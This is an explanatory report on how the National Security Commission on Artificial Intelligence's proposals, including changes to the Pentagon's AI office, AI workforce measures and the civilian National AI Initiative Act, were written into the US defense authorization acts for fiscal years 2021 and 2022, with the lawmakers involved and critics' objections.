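# The lawmakers who put AI commission recommendations into the US defense bills for fiscal years 2021 and 2022

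## How the commission's proposals reached the defense bill

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body of 15 members that advised Congress and the president on AI and national security from 2018 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission sent Congress draft legal text along with its recommendations. A small group of lawmakers and committee staff then put many of the proposals into the fiscal year 2021 and 2022 versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending.

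In the House, Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik worked on the commission's proposals through the Armed Services Committee, and Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas did so through the Science Committee. Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Mike Rounds worked on them in the Senate.

### The commission and its quarterly memos

Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a House bill for a national AI commission on 20 March 2018. She recalled the date at a September 2020 hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). Congress created the commission later that year through section 1051 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, and later versions of that annual bill included recommendations from the commission.

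According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress asked the commissioners to find ways to "advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense needs. As part of that task, they were to examine national competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, international cooperation, data standards, the risks of military use and ethical concerns.

The commissioners decided early on to publish recommendations in quarterly memos as well as in a final report. They released the first memo, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), in March 2020, explaining that AI was changing too fast for them to wait a year and that the timing also had to fit the legislative calendar. The president had just sent Congress his budget request, and committees were starting work on the bills for fiscal year 2021. Proposals held until the final report in March 2021 would have missed that cycle. In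 September 2020, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told the House in *Joint Written Testimony* (2020) that they had chosen this approach "in coordination with" the Armed Services Committees of both chambers. By then they had made more than 80 recommendations.

The March memo dealt with research funding, the Pentagon's organization, hiring and training, microchips and 5G networks, alliances, and ethics. A classified annex covered foreign threats. One appendix estimated the cost of the proposals. Another presented many of them as draft sections of a bill, which the commission's staff said they had written mainly with the NDAA in mind.

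The shortest item concerned the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office. The commissioners wanted its director to remain a three-star officer with operational experience. The draft text was a single sentence providing that an officer appointed as director "shall, while so serving, have the grade of lieutenant general or vice admiral". It omitted the requirement of operational experience, which is harder to put into a statute. Other items ran to several pages and amended existing law subsection by subsection. A note at the head of the appendix described the text as the commission staff's "best effort" and deferred to members of Congress, their staff and Congress's legislative lawyers on drafting and policy.

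### The path of a provision

A commission cannot introduce legislation, so each recommendation needed a sponsor in Congress. The sponsor could offer the text at markup, when a committee amends a bill before it goes to the full chamber, or later as a floor amendment. The House and Senate each write their own NDAA, so a proposal might appear in only one bill, in both, or in a different form in each. Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single text in conference, where they can keep, rewrite or drop a provision. Both chambers vote on that text before it goes to the president.

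Some proposals appeared in the reports that the Armed Services Committees publish alongside their bills, which is a weaker form than bill text. These reports give the Pentagon instructions on many subjects. The instructions are not legally binding, as Towell (2021) explains in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, but officials generally treat them as a mandate to act. Schmidt and colleagues wrote that their recommendation on the JAIC director's rank had appeared in the Senate committee's report rather than in a section of its bill.

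Lawmakers also narrowed some proposals. The commission wanted government laboratories in the Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security and in the intelligence agencies to hire university faculty as part-time researchers. Both chambers' bills limited the idea to the Defense Department, most likely because the Armed Services Committees write law for that department and have to negotiate with other committees to cover other agencies.

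The House and Senate passed separate versions of the fiscal year 2021 bill in July 2020. The House approved the conference text by 335 votes to 78 on 8 December, and the Senate approved it by 84 to 13 on 11 December. President Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December. According to Towell, his objections included the renaming of bases that honored Confederate officers and limits on the president's power to withdraw troops from Europe, Africa and South Korea. Trump had also wanted the bill to revise Section 230, a law that protects internet companies when they block content. None of these objections concerned AI. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on 28 December, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021, making the bill law with its AI provisions included.

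The Senate never passed its own version of the FY2022 bill, so there was no formal conference that year. Leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees instead negotiated a common text, which both chambers passed in December 2021.

The veto fight shows why members try to put AI proposals in this bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe it in *The NDAA* as one of the few "must-pass" bills that Congress takes up each year. A separate AI bill needs its own floor time in both chambers, and most bills never get it. An AI section in the NDAA moves through Congress with military pay and shipbuilding, and Congress had enacted an NDAA every year for six decades. Lawmakers had also long used the bill for wider purposes. The Nunn-Lugar program, a large nonproliferation effort, began as a proposed NDAA amendment. Kraus (2026) concluded in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation,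 and China Decoupling* that most significant federal lawmaking on AI still happens in the NDAA.

The bill provides no money. It authorizes programs and may suggest sums for them, but agencies can spend only what Congress grants in a separate appropriations act, and the authorized amounts do not bind the members who write that act. Towell adds that the NDAA has nonetheless been a reliable sign of what Congress is willing to fund.

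The commission planned around this split. For the Pentagon, it mostly proposed moving money within the existing budget. For civilian agencies, it asked for new money, including $450 million for the National Science Foundation, as part of a plan to double non-defense AI research funding to $2 billion in a single year. Only the appropriations committees could provide that money, so an NDAA provision on civilian research could not by itself fulfill the commission's request.

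### The staff on both sides

Staff do much of the work of turning a memo into a bill, and there is little public record of it. The House Armed Services Committee lists Bess Dopkeen and Eric Snelgrove as the professional staff members of the subcommittee where Langevin was chair and Stefanik was the senior Republican. At the September 2020 hearing, Stefanik thanked Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, and noted how closely his team was working with the subcommittee's staff. Schmidt told the members that the commission had been "working hard with you and your staffs" to make its ideas specific. NSCAI named Michael Lueptow as its general counsel.

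The hearing transcript and the commission's staff list do not credit any person with a particular clause. They also do not name the staff who handled the proposals for the Senate Armed Services Committee or the House Science Committee.

At the same hearing, Langevin asked which other committees the commission was meeting. Schmidt answered that the two Armed Services Committees controlled the area. Work added the intelligence committees and promised a fuller answer in writing. That answer listed twelve committees, including the House Science Committee, in addition to the six that formally oversaw the commission. The commissioners explained that research funding, the workforce and ethical standards often begin with committees outside defense.

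### Originated, endorsed or already under way

A proposal can appear in both a commission memo and the NDAA even if the commission did not originate it. The memo and the law can be related in three ways, which justify different claims about the commission's influence.

Some provisions clearly originated with the commission. Its March 2020 memo contained draft text for a pilot program in which hiring managers would judge applicants for AI jobs by electronic portfolios of their work. A few months later, the House bill included a section on such a program. Langevin said the House had included eleven provisions based on the memo, most of them about the workforce.

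The commission also endorsed proposals that others had written. The main example is the CHIPS for America Act, a plan to strengthen semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. Lawmakers had introduced it as a standalone bill in each chamber. The House then included its provisions in a section of the House NDAA, and the Senate added them by amendment. Schmidt and colleagues said that the commission "strongly supports" these provisions and urged Congress to fund them in full. Congress authorized the semiconductor programs in the FY2021 act but did not fund them until August 2022, through the CHIPS and Science Act.

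In other cases, Congress was already working toward the same goals as the commission. The March 2020 memo called for AI training across the defense workforce, but Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to write an AI education strategy in the previous year's NDAA. Congress was also already working on the civilian research legislation that became Division E of the FY2021 act, and the commissioners said they shared its priorities.

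Many provisions fall between these cases. For instance, both chambers wanted a national strategy for microelectronics, and the commissioners judged the House version closer to their own advice. Here the commission may have shaped the details of something Congress would have done anyway. It is hard to tell from the documents how much it shaped them, because similar wording can also come from two groups of staff talking to each other for months.

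### How many recommendations became law

The commission counted "over 19" of its recommendations in the FY2021 act, Leishman reported in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (2024). Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave the number as 19 in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Nineteen is a little under a quarter of the 80 or more recommendations that the commissioners had made by September 2020. That is a respectable share, since some of the recommendations were for the executive branch and needed no law.

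Rigler's examples suggest a generous count, however. One is a test of recruits' computational thinking, but Schmidt and colleagues had described the Senate's text as a variation on their proposal. Another is funding for non-defense AI research, which Congress was pursuing through the civilian research law and which the NDAA could authorize but not provide. The 19 therefore probably include some provisions that Congress altered and others that the commission did not originate. The figure is best read as a count of where the act and the commission's advice agree.

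The Batch, citing an article in Wired, gave a much larger figure, reporting that lawmakers had written the commission's recommendations into more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. That cannot be literally correct, because fewer than 190 bills became law that year, and most had nothing to do with AI. Congress numbers its laws in order within each two-year term, and the FY2022 defense act, which President Biden signed in the last week of December 2021, was the 81st law (Public Law 117-81) of the Congress that had convened that January. Adding the bills from the previous Congress that became law in the first days of 2021 still leaves the total below 190. Wired may have counted bills that members introduced, or separate provisions within bills, but The Batch does not explain the unit, so the figure cannot be used to measure what Congress enacted.

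### Criticism of the commission's influence

The commission's influence troubled some observers because its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, all from companies that sell computing services to government. The Batch summarized critics' worries that close ties between the military and private companies could create an incentive for conflict, and that promoting military AI could set off an arms race like the nuclear one. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology and war, wrote a critique of six premises she thought the final report had left unexamined, and Hendrix (2021) interviewed her about it.

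The draft legislation illustrates the worry about industry. In March 2020 the commission proposed a shared national supply of computing power and data for researchers, which its draft text defined as a "cloud-based system". Four of the commissioners came from companies that sell cloud computing. That does not show that anyone wrote the clause to benefit a company, since the same draft left the design and ownership to a government task force, and academic researchers had good reasons to want the resource. Congress also did not adopt every proposal unchanged. For example, the commission had asked for a committee on emerging technology that would bring together leaders of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but the House left the intelligence agencies out.

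In its final report, the commission responded to such concerns by saying that it had made recommendations only after hundreds of discussions with civil society, companies and government, and that it had posted more than 700 pages of draft material for public comment. In testimony that same month, NSCAI (2021) described its members as a diverse group of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals whom Congress and the executive branch had nominated. The consultation and published drafts are a fair reply to a charge of secrecy, but they do less to address the complaint about industry's place on the commission, because consultation did not give outside groups a vote.

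In *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticized the commission for offering Congress no substantive limits on the use of AI, though EPIC had urged it to propose such limits the year before. EPIC also objected that the commission had declined to endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. It credited the commissioners with proposing risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a stronger role for the federal privacy oversight board. The commissioners also proposed a task force to make recommendations on legal restrictions, but EPIC said the commission "cannot simply kick the can down the road" when governments, civil society and private companies had already done so much of the groundwork.

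According to Davis Wright Tremaine's (2021) summary of the final report, the commissioners held that public trust in the security agencies' use of AI depends on assurance that it will respect privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. EPIC's description of the gap is still accurate. The commission could draft a clause on the rank of a single officer, so it could also have drafted a prohibition, but for most uses of AI it chose to recommend procedures.

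The two sides also disagree about the commission's openness. NSCAI cited its five public plenary sessions and its release of more than 2,500 pages of records as evidence of its commitment to transparency. EPIC sued the commission in federal court in 2019 to enforce its transparency obligations, and won. EPIC says the lawsuit forced the commission to open its meetings and disclose thousands of pages.

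## Langevin and Stefanik: the Pentagon's AI office and workforce

Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging technology, and Elise Stefanik was its ranking member, or senior minority member. The full committee's chairman, Adam Smith of Washington, and its ranking member, Mac Thornberry of Texas, backed Langevin and Stefanik's AI proposals.

Langevin and Stefanik put forward two packages of eleven items each, one in 2020 and one in 2021. The first consisted of provisions in the House bill for fiscal year 2021, based on the commission's March 2020 memo. The second consisted of amendments to the fiscal year 2022 bill. The committee adopted these amendments by voice vote after the commission had published its final report.

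Schmidt and colleagues matched their advice to section 217 and sections 241 through 249 of the House bill for fiscal year 2021. Those ten sections probably make up nearly all of the 2020 package. Six concern the workforce, which fits Langevin's remark that most of the package did. At a March 2021 hearing, Langevin said the package had "yielded 13 provisions" in the FY2021 act (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). He did not explain why the number had risen from eleven. Negotiators may have split some sections or added Senate text on the same subjects.

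AI was only part of Langevin's work on that bill. He also sat on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar advisory body on cybersecurity. He said in the House debate on the final text that the bill contained 27 of that commission's recommendations (*Conference Report on H.R. 6395*, Congressional Record, 2020).

### Why they took up the proposals

Stefanik argued mainly from competition with China. In March 2021 she told the subcommittee that China would achieve superiority in AI within a decade unless the United States solved its organizational and investment problems by 2025. Schmidt and his fellow commissioners had written, a little more cautiously, that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States if trends did not change. Stefanik concluded that the Pentagon had to accept more risk and that Congress should support it in doing so.

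Langevin talked more about people. "Great power competition is also a race for talent," he said in September 2020. He argued that open, federally funded research had made American universities a recruiting system for the whole economy, but acknowledged that this openness is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's need for secrecy.

Both sponsors also wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster. Stefanik blamed an "onerous acquisition process" for keeping companies away. In the December 2020 debate, Smith called the Pentagon "woefully behind" in using new technology. He thought it favored large companies and existing suppliers, so small firms with good ideas gave up trying to sell to it.

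The sponsors spoke in favor of safeguards as well as speed. According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript of the 2020 hearing, Stefanik said that standards, ethical principles, accountability and an appropriate level of human oversight would be critical to public trust. Langevin said in 2021 that respect for human rights in building and using AI "sets our Nation apart". Neither explained how the Pentagon should choose when oversight slowed adoption, and the provisions they sponsored left that choice largely to the department.

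### Who the JAIC's director reports to

The best-documented proposal in the 2020 package was to move the JAIC higher in the Pentagon hierarchy. A June 2018 memo had put the center under the chief information officer, who runs the department's computing and networks. The commission wanted the center's director to report to the Secretary of Defense, or to the Deputy Secretary if the Secretary delegated the task. It argued that AI projects needed the department's top leaders to protect and prioritize them.

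Langevin's subcommittee had draft text by the end of April 2020, about a month after the commission's memo. Section 215 of that draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*, would give the deputy secretary direct authority over the JAIC, with no time limit, but still let the deputy secretary pass administrative work to the chief information officer. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense* described this as essentially a move one step up the chain of command. The House bill later included the change as section 217.

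At the September 2020 hearing, Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, pointed out that the Secretary of Defense could move the center at any time without a new law. She asked why that had not happened and why senators should agree to require it.

Robert Work answered that the department was happy with the JAIC's progress under Dana Deasy, then the chief information officer. For the longer term, the commission wanted the chief information officer to concentrate on infrastructure, such as cloud computing and data, while the JAIC concentrated on applications of AI. Work had recommended the change "over time" but had also called it the fastest route to transformation, so Houlahan pressed him for a date. He replied that sooner was better. Schmidt added that two or three years earlier some people in the Pentagon had not wanted the JAIC to exist, and that a Secretary had forced the matter.

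In section 232 of *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), the U.S. Congress required the director of the Pentagon's AI office to report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority" for two years after the act became law. The arrangement would continue after that only if the deputy secretary decided it should and notified the defense committees at least 30 days before the two years ended.

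Press accounts differ on whom the director reported to. The text of section 232 contradicts a March 2021 report by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the director now reported to the Secretary.

The commission therefore got the less senior of its two options, with an expiry date that the subcommittee's draft had lacked. Section 232 also required the Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days so that the JAIC's director could find, use and share data and AI models held by the armed forces. This access may have mattered as much as the JAIC's rank, because without it a central AI office would have to ask each service for the material it needed.

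### The JAIC's successor

The JAIC lasted less than a year and a half after the act. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which also reported to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) notes that Hicks cited the law Congress had just amended as the basis for that reporting line.

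On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the JAIC's first director, said that moving an office out from under the top leadership signals to the force that its work is not a priority, whatever the intention.

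Feinberg took the opposite view in his memo, arguing that one official in charge of research, engineering and deployment would deliver AI faster. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took the same position in *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025). The office still reported to the research under secretary in May 2026, when Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had created an opportunity to "move much more quickly".

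Mapes had an obvious interest in defending the arrangement, and the best available comparison supports Shanahan's position. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary. Senior defense officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence", and in the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 Congress ordered the unit's director to report to the Secretary of Defense.

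Congress could also set the CDAO's reporting line by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service. The guarantee in the FY2021 act expired on 1 January 2023 unless a deputy secretary had extended it, and the Service mentions no extension.

### The advisory board, purchasing power and steering committee

The subcommittee's April 2020 draft also included a JAIC board of directors, with senior Pentagon officials and civilians from outside the department as members. Schmidt and colleagues did not mention this board when they reviewed the provisions they supported, so it was probably the subcommittee's own idea.

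Congress changed the board into a board of advisors in section 233. The Secretary would appoint outside experts from universities and companies, who would meet at least once a quarter and advise on technology, the workforce, supply chains and ethics. They would report to Congress each year through September 2024. The change removed Pentagon officials from the board and left it with no power to direct the center.

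The act also let the JAIC's director buy AI systems worth up to $75 million a year, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. Until then, the center had relied more on other offices to sign its contracts.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked at the 2020 hearing what structural change would get new technology into use, given that the Pentagon's incentives discourage it. Work proposed combining the JAIC's move with a steering committee on emerging technology. The committee would decide how to combine new technologies for military advantage, and the JAIC would work on individual applications. He wanted the committee's four members to be the Pentagon's deputy secretary, its under secretary for research, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

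Section 236 weakened this proposal in two ways. It allowed the Secretary to establish the committee but did not require it. It also kept the membership the House had proposed, which left out the intelligence agencies and included only one intelligence official, the Pentagon's own under secretary for intelligence and security. The commissioners had called a link between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies a central goal of the proposal. Work was still asking for a committee with three chairs in March 2021, more than two months after the act became law. The section expired on 1 October 2024.

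Congress also narrowed a proposal on ethics. The commission wanted the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI to assess whether they had enough expertise to acquire and use AI responsibly. Section 235 required only the Pentagon to do this assessment, within 180 days, and then brief Congress.

An official at the JAIC welcomed sections 233 and 235, telling Nextgov that they could help the center put the department's ethics principles into practice (*How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy'*, 2021). The sections created a duty to look for gaps in expertise, but neither prohibited any use of AI or stopped the Pentagon from buying a system that failed an ethical review. They therefore provided only part of the accountability that Stefanik had described.

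### The workforce measures

José-Marie Griffiths, a university president, led the commission's work on the workforce. Her group had interviewed more than 150 experts on AI and personnel. She told the subcommittee that when organizations fail to adopt AI, the cause is almost always a shortage of qualified engineers and of senior leaders who can set priorities. Problems with buying software or managing data often result from a lack of training too.

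She asked Congress to keep seven measures in the final bill. Schmidt and colleagues gave their section numbers in the House and Senate versions.

| Measure | Section in the 2020 bills | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI courses for human resources staff | House 242 | Better recruitment of AI specialists |
| Unclassified workspaces | House 243 | Useful work for new employees who are waiting for security clearances |
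| Pilot program for electronic portfolios | House 244 | A fairer test of self-taught applicants, based on their past work |
| Tracking and rewards for AI training | House 245 | A way to find AI skills among existing staff |
| Part-time jobs for university faculty | House 246, Senate 216 | Outside expertise in government laboratories |
| More staff exchanges with companies | House 249 | Experience in AI companies for Pentagon staff, and the reverse |
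| Computational thinking in the military aptitude test | Senate 239 | A systematic way to spot recruits with a talent for AI |

Langevin counted 13 enacted provisions, most of them on the workforce, which suggests that most of this list survived in some form. He did not itemize the 13. The commission's spokesperson named the aptitude test as one of its successes.

*Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes one Pentagon hiring measure missing from Griffiths's list. Section 1751 gave the Secretary 180 days to review the department's guidance on using direct hiring, a quicker way to recruit civilians, for AI and software staff. The section was also meant to make the leaders of each organization more responsible for the results.

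### The 2021 amendments

The commission's final report gave the sponsors much more material. Langevin counted over 100 recommendations, more than 50 of them in the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. In a press release archived by Vote Smart, a group that collects politicians' public statements, he said that future battles would depend less on any particular weapon than on connecting systems and analyzing data from hundreds of sensors. Stefanik said the new amendments would help the United States keep its global lead.

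The release described three of the eleven amendments in some detail:

- A Chief Digital Recruiting Officer, an idea that also had a Senate version, would work on attracting and keeping people with digital skills.
- The Pentagon would write its science and technology strategy once every four years, to give research time to produce results. The strategy would cover near-term and long-term goals, stress ethical use, and feed into the broader National Defense Strategy.
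- A separate strategy would cover competition over information, including the ways AI helps influence operations.

None of the three appears in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022). Their absence is a reason to doubt that they became law as the House wrote them, but it does not prove that negotiators dropped them, because a general science strategy or a personnel post could easily fall outside a list of AI provisions.

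Other parts of the final act clearly follow the commission's advice, whether or not they began as one of the eleven amendments. The commissioners had asked for performance goals for AI readiness, and section 226 required the Pentagon to set objectives for using AI and decide how to measure progress. They had also asked for better education of senior leaders, and section 228 created courses on emerging technology that would become compulsory within five years for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives. Section 227 made it easier for parts of the Pentagon to hire leading AI companies through the JAIC's shared development program.

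Section 232 of the FY2022 act, unrelated to the JAIC section of the same number, dealt with a problem Stefanik had raised in 2020, when she called data sets "the fuel for AI" and asked how to get past barriers to using them, such as secrecy rules and companies' property rights. Work told her about Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Its team could not train the software at first because all the video was secret. When Work asked about declassifying it, he learned that this was easy and would not affect security. He wanted the JAIC and the Pentagon's chief data officer to have the power to declassify data for such purposes.

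Congress was more cautious, and in Section 232 it authorized the Secretary to study whether to create collections of training data that government and private developers could use. The Pentagon had 270 days to recommend for or against a pilot program. The collections could hold only unclassified data, so the section did not help with material like the Maven video, which developers could not use until someone declassified it.

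The U.S. Congress used *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* to follow up on the commission's recommendations that it had not enacted. The section required the Secretary to report every year for two years on each recommendation the commission had made to the Pentagon. The report had to include a timeline, a plan and any extra money or authority needed for each recommendation the Secretary accepted, and a justification for each one the Secretary rejected or said the department was already carrying out. The section also required annual briefings on progress and spending.

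These reports would be the best evidence of the commission's effect on the Pentagon, since they would separate changes the commission prompted from work already under way. But they go to the congressional defense committees, and section 247 does not require anyone to publish them.

### The proposals that failed

The sponsors' most ambitious ideas about talent were less successful. In 2020, Langevin and Stefanik introduced a bill to keep foreign experts in the United States. Speakers at the hearing called it the Pathway Act. Langevin said it would let the Secretary of Defense designate critical fields of study. The program would start with ten people, and Langevin hoped to expand it quickly.

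Schmidt supported the bill. He said that Chinese graduate students had worked on many of the best American AI papers and that research would suffer without them. He also argued that if such people went home, they would start companies that competed with American ones. But the commissioners also saw a security risk in some foreign research ties, and in their final report they asked for both stricter visa vetting and easier immigration for skilled workers.

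The commission's largest workforce proposal was a U.S. Digital Service Academy, a university whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian work. Houlahan called it "a really intriguing concept", and Schmidt said there was "infinite appetite" for it if someone could find the money. In March 2021, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was preparing a bill to create the academy.

Stefanik supported the idea but asked what the obstacles were. Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner, said some people questioned the cost and the need for another service academy. The first class would also take up to seven years to graduate. Stefanik pointed out that this was well past the commission's 2025 target and asked what could be done sooner.

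One of Clyburn's answers was a National Reserve Digital Corps, in which civilian technologists would work for the government at least 38 days a year. In 2020, Houlahan, who had gone through the military's officer training program for college students, asked whether the corps would work the same way. Schmidt said it was closer to the military reserves, because members would keep their ordinary jobs and employers would have to release them for service.

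In March 2021 the commissioners were still asking Congress for the academy, the reserve corps and immigration reform, so the FY2021 act had not included them. Stanford HAI's summary of the FY2022 act does not list them, so Congress most likely left them out again. All three went beyond the Armed Services Committee's usual jurisdiction, into immigration law and the civilian workforce of other agencies. The FY2022 act contained two much smaller measures. Section 1118 required the government's personnel office to create or update job categories for software and data specialists, and section 557 formally established a Naval Community College that would teach AI among other technical subjects.

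## Johnson and Lucas: the civilian AI research law

Division E of the FY2021 act, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, is a civilian research law inside a defense act. It takes up 63 of the bill's 4,517 pages, according to *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The law's original sponsors were Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who was its ranking member. Neither was on the Armed Services Committee.

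### From the Science Committee to the defense bill

Johnson and Lucas introduced H.R. 6216 on 12 March 2020 with two more members from each party. The bill, the U.S. Congress's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), began by stating that researchers had limited access to good data and computing power, that there were too few standards for testing AI systems before and after release, and that federal funding did too little to support large projects across disciplines. The sponsors proposed a coordinated program of research, education and standards to address these problems.

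The bill had broad support. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists Amazon Web Services, IBM, Carnegie Mellon University and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, among the bill's endorsers. But the bill never left the committee, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as dead.

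Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who sat on both the Science and Armed Services Committees, moved the text forward by offering an amendment based on H.R. 6216 at the Armed Services markup on 1 July 2020. The amendment was part of a package of more than 50. In its log of the markup, the House Armed Services Committee (2020) summarized Horn's amendment: "Establishes a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative."

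By the time the House took up the defense bill on 20 July, the amendment had become Division E. The bill's opening, printed in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), still described an act of "four divisions" but listed five. The drafters probably added the AI division late and didn't update the number.

During the floor debate, the House added a proposal from Conor Lamb, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Mike Garcia, a California Republican. The proposal directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to set up an AI center within its environmental data branch, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020). The House passed the whole bill by 295 votes to 125 on 21 July.

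### What changed before enactment

The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent of Division E, so negotiators could have dropped it. On 21 August, six organizations representing computing researchers, engineers, a university and civil society wrote to the leaders of both Armed Services Committees, asking them to keep Division E (ASME, *In Support of the Inclusion on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, 2020).

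The negotiators kept it, after what CNAS called "painstaking negotiations" and sign-off from nearly 20 committees. Reflecting how many committees had an interest, the act sends the initiative's annual report to fifteen of them, up from two in H.R. 6216.

| Subject | H.R. 6216 as introduced | Division E as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statements | Compulsory in grant proposals to the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department | A report to Congress on options for requiring them |
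| Outside advisory committee | Under the Secretary of Energy | Under the Secretary of Commerce |
| Defense Department | Excluded from the agencies that could fund AI institutes | Included |
| Computing for researchers | A study by Congress's audit office | A task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) |

Some of these changes came before the conference. CSET's *Congress Advances Plethora of S&T Provisions in NDAA* (2020) compared the two chambers' bills and noted that the House bill already included the NAIRR task force.

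The House's clearest concession in conference was on ethics. H.R. 6216 would have required applicants to describe the foreseeable risks of their research to society, and officials would have considered the statement before making an award. Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020) described the final language as "less prescriptive", which understates the change, because the enacted text does not require any applicant to write a statement.

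The association also noticed that negotiators had removed language on creating "voluntary standards", and guessed that the Senate Commerce Committee was planning its own bill on the subject. Negotiators had dropped support for voluntary standards from the initiative's list of general activities, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, kept its own standards work under a separate section.

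Other additions protected the intelligence agencies by barring the initiative from directing intelligence activities, changing the classification of information or affecting secret sources and methods. H.R. 6216 had none of these limits, which were probably needed to win the intelligence committees' agreement.

The Senate side accepted a large civilian program that its bill had lacked. The negotiators also left the Science Committee's funding levels unchanged.

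### What Division E set up

The law is now the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). It centers on a coordinating office in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The coordinating office is a point of contact on federal AI work and supports two committees.

The law set up two committees. One is made up of officials from across government agencies. It had two years to write a strategic plan for AI research, must update the plan at least every three years, and proposes a coordinated budget each year. The other is the National AI Advisory Committee, whose members come from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. They advise the president on subjects including competitiveness, jobs, legal accountability and progress toward artificial general intelligence. Congress also gave the advisory committee a subcommittee to consider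 law enforcement matters such as bias in facial recognition. H.R. 6216 had not included this subcommittee.

Most of the research would take place at AI research institutes funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Each institute is a partnership of several organizations and works either on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a general problem, such as trustworthiness. Awards last five years and are renewable. NSF had already invited bids for its first AI institutes in 2019, so the law gave an existing program a firmer basis.

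NSF must also fund AI research and education more widely. Division E added grants to help universities hire AI faculty. It also added a five-year trial of faster grants, with AI as the first topic. The Energy Department's program uses the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories. The program's research topics include explaining how AI systems reach their results, reducing bias, and making systems safe and secure.

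NIST had two years to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI, the task that mattered most to several of the bill's business supporters. H.R. 6216 described the framework as a voluntary guide that would define terms such as safety, fairness and transparency, give steps for reducing risks, and avoid requiring any particular product. BSA, a software trade group, said such a framework would increase public trust. IBM and the software company Workday also singled it out for praise. The same companies would probably have been less enthusiastic about a compulsory framework.

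The act kept Lamb and Garcia's NOAA center but no longer specified where in the agency it should be. The center's job is to coordinate AI work across NOAA, train staff and prepare the agency's data for use in AI.

### The authorized money

Division E authorized about $6.35 billion over five years. NSF had the largest share.

| Agency | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2025 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
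| NSF | $868 million | $1,055 million | $4,796 million |
| Energy Department | $200 million | $262 million | $1,150 million |
| NIST | $64 million | $94 million | $391 million |
| NOAA | $10 million | None | $10 million |

These sums were only authorizations, and they came too late to influence the first year's spending. President Trump signed the appropriations act for fiscal year 2021 on 27 December 2020, five days before Division E became law. The timing was worst for the NOAA center, because the law authorized money for it only in fiscal year 2021.

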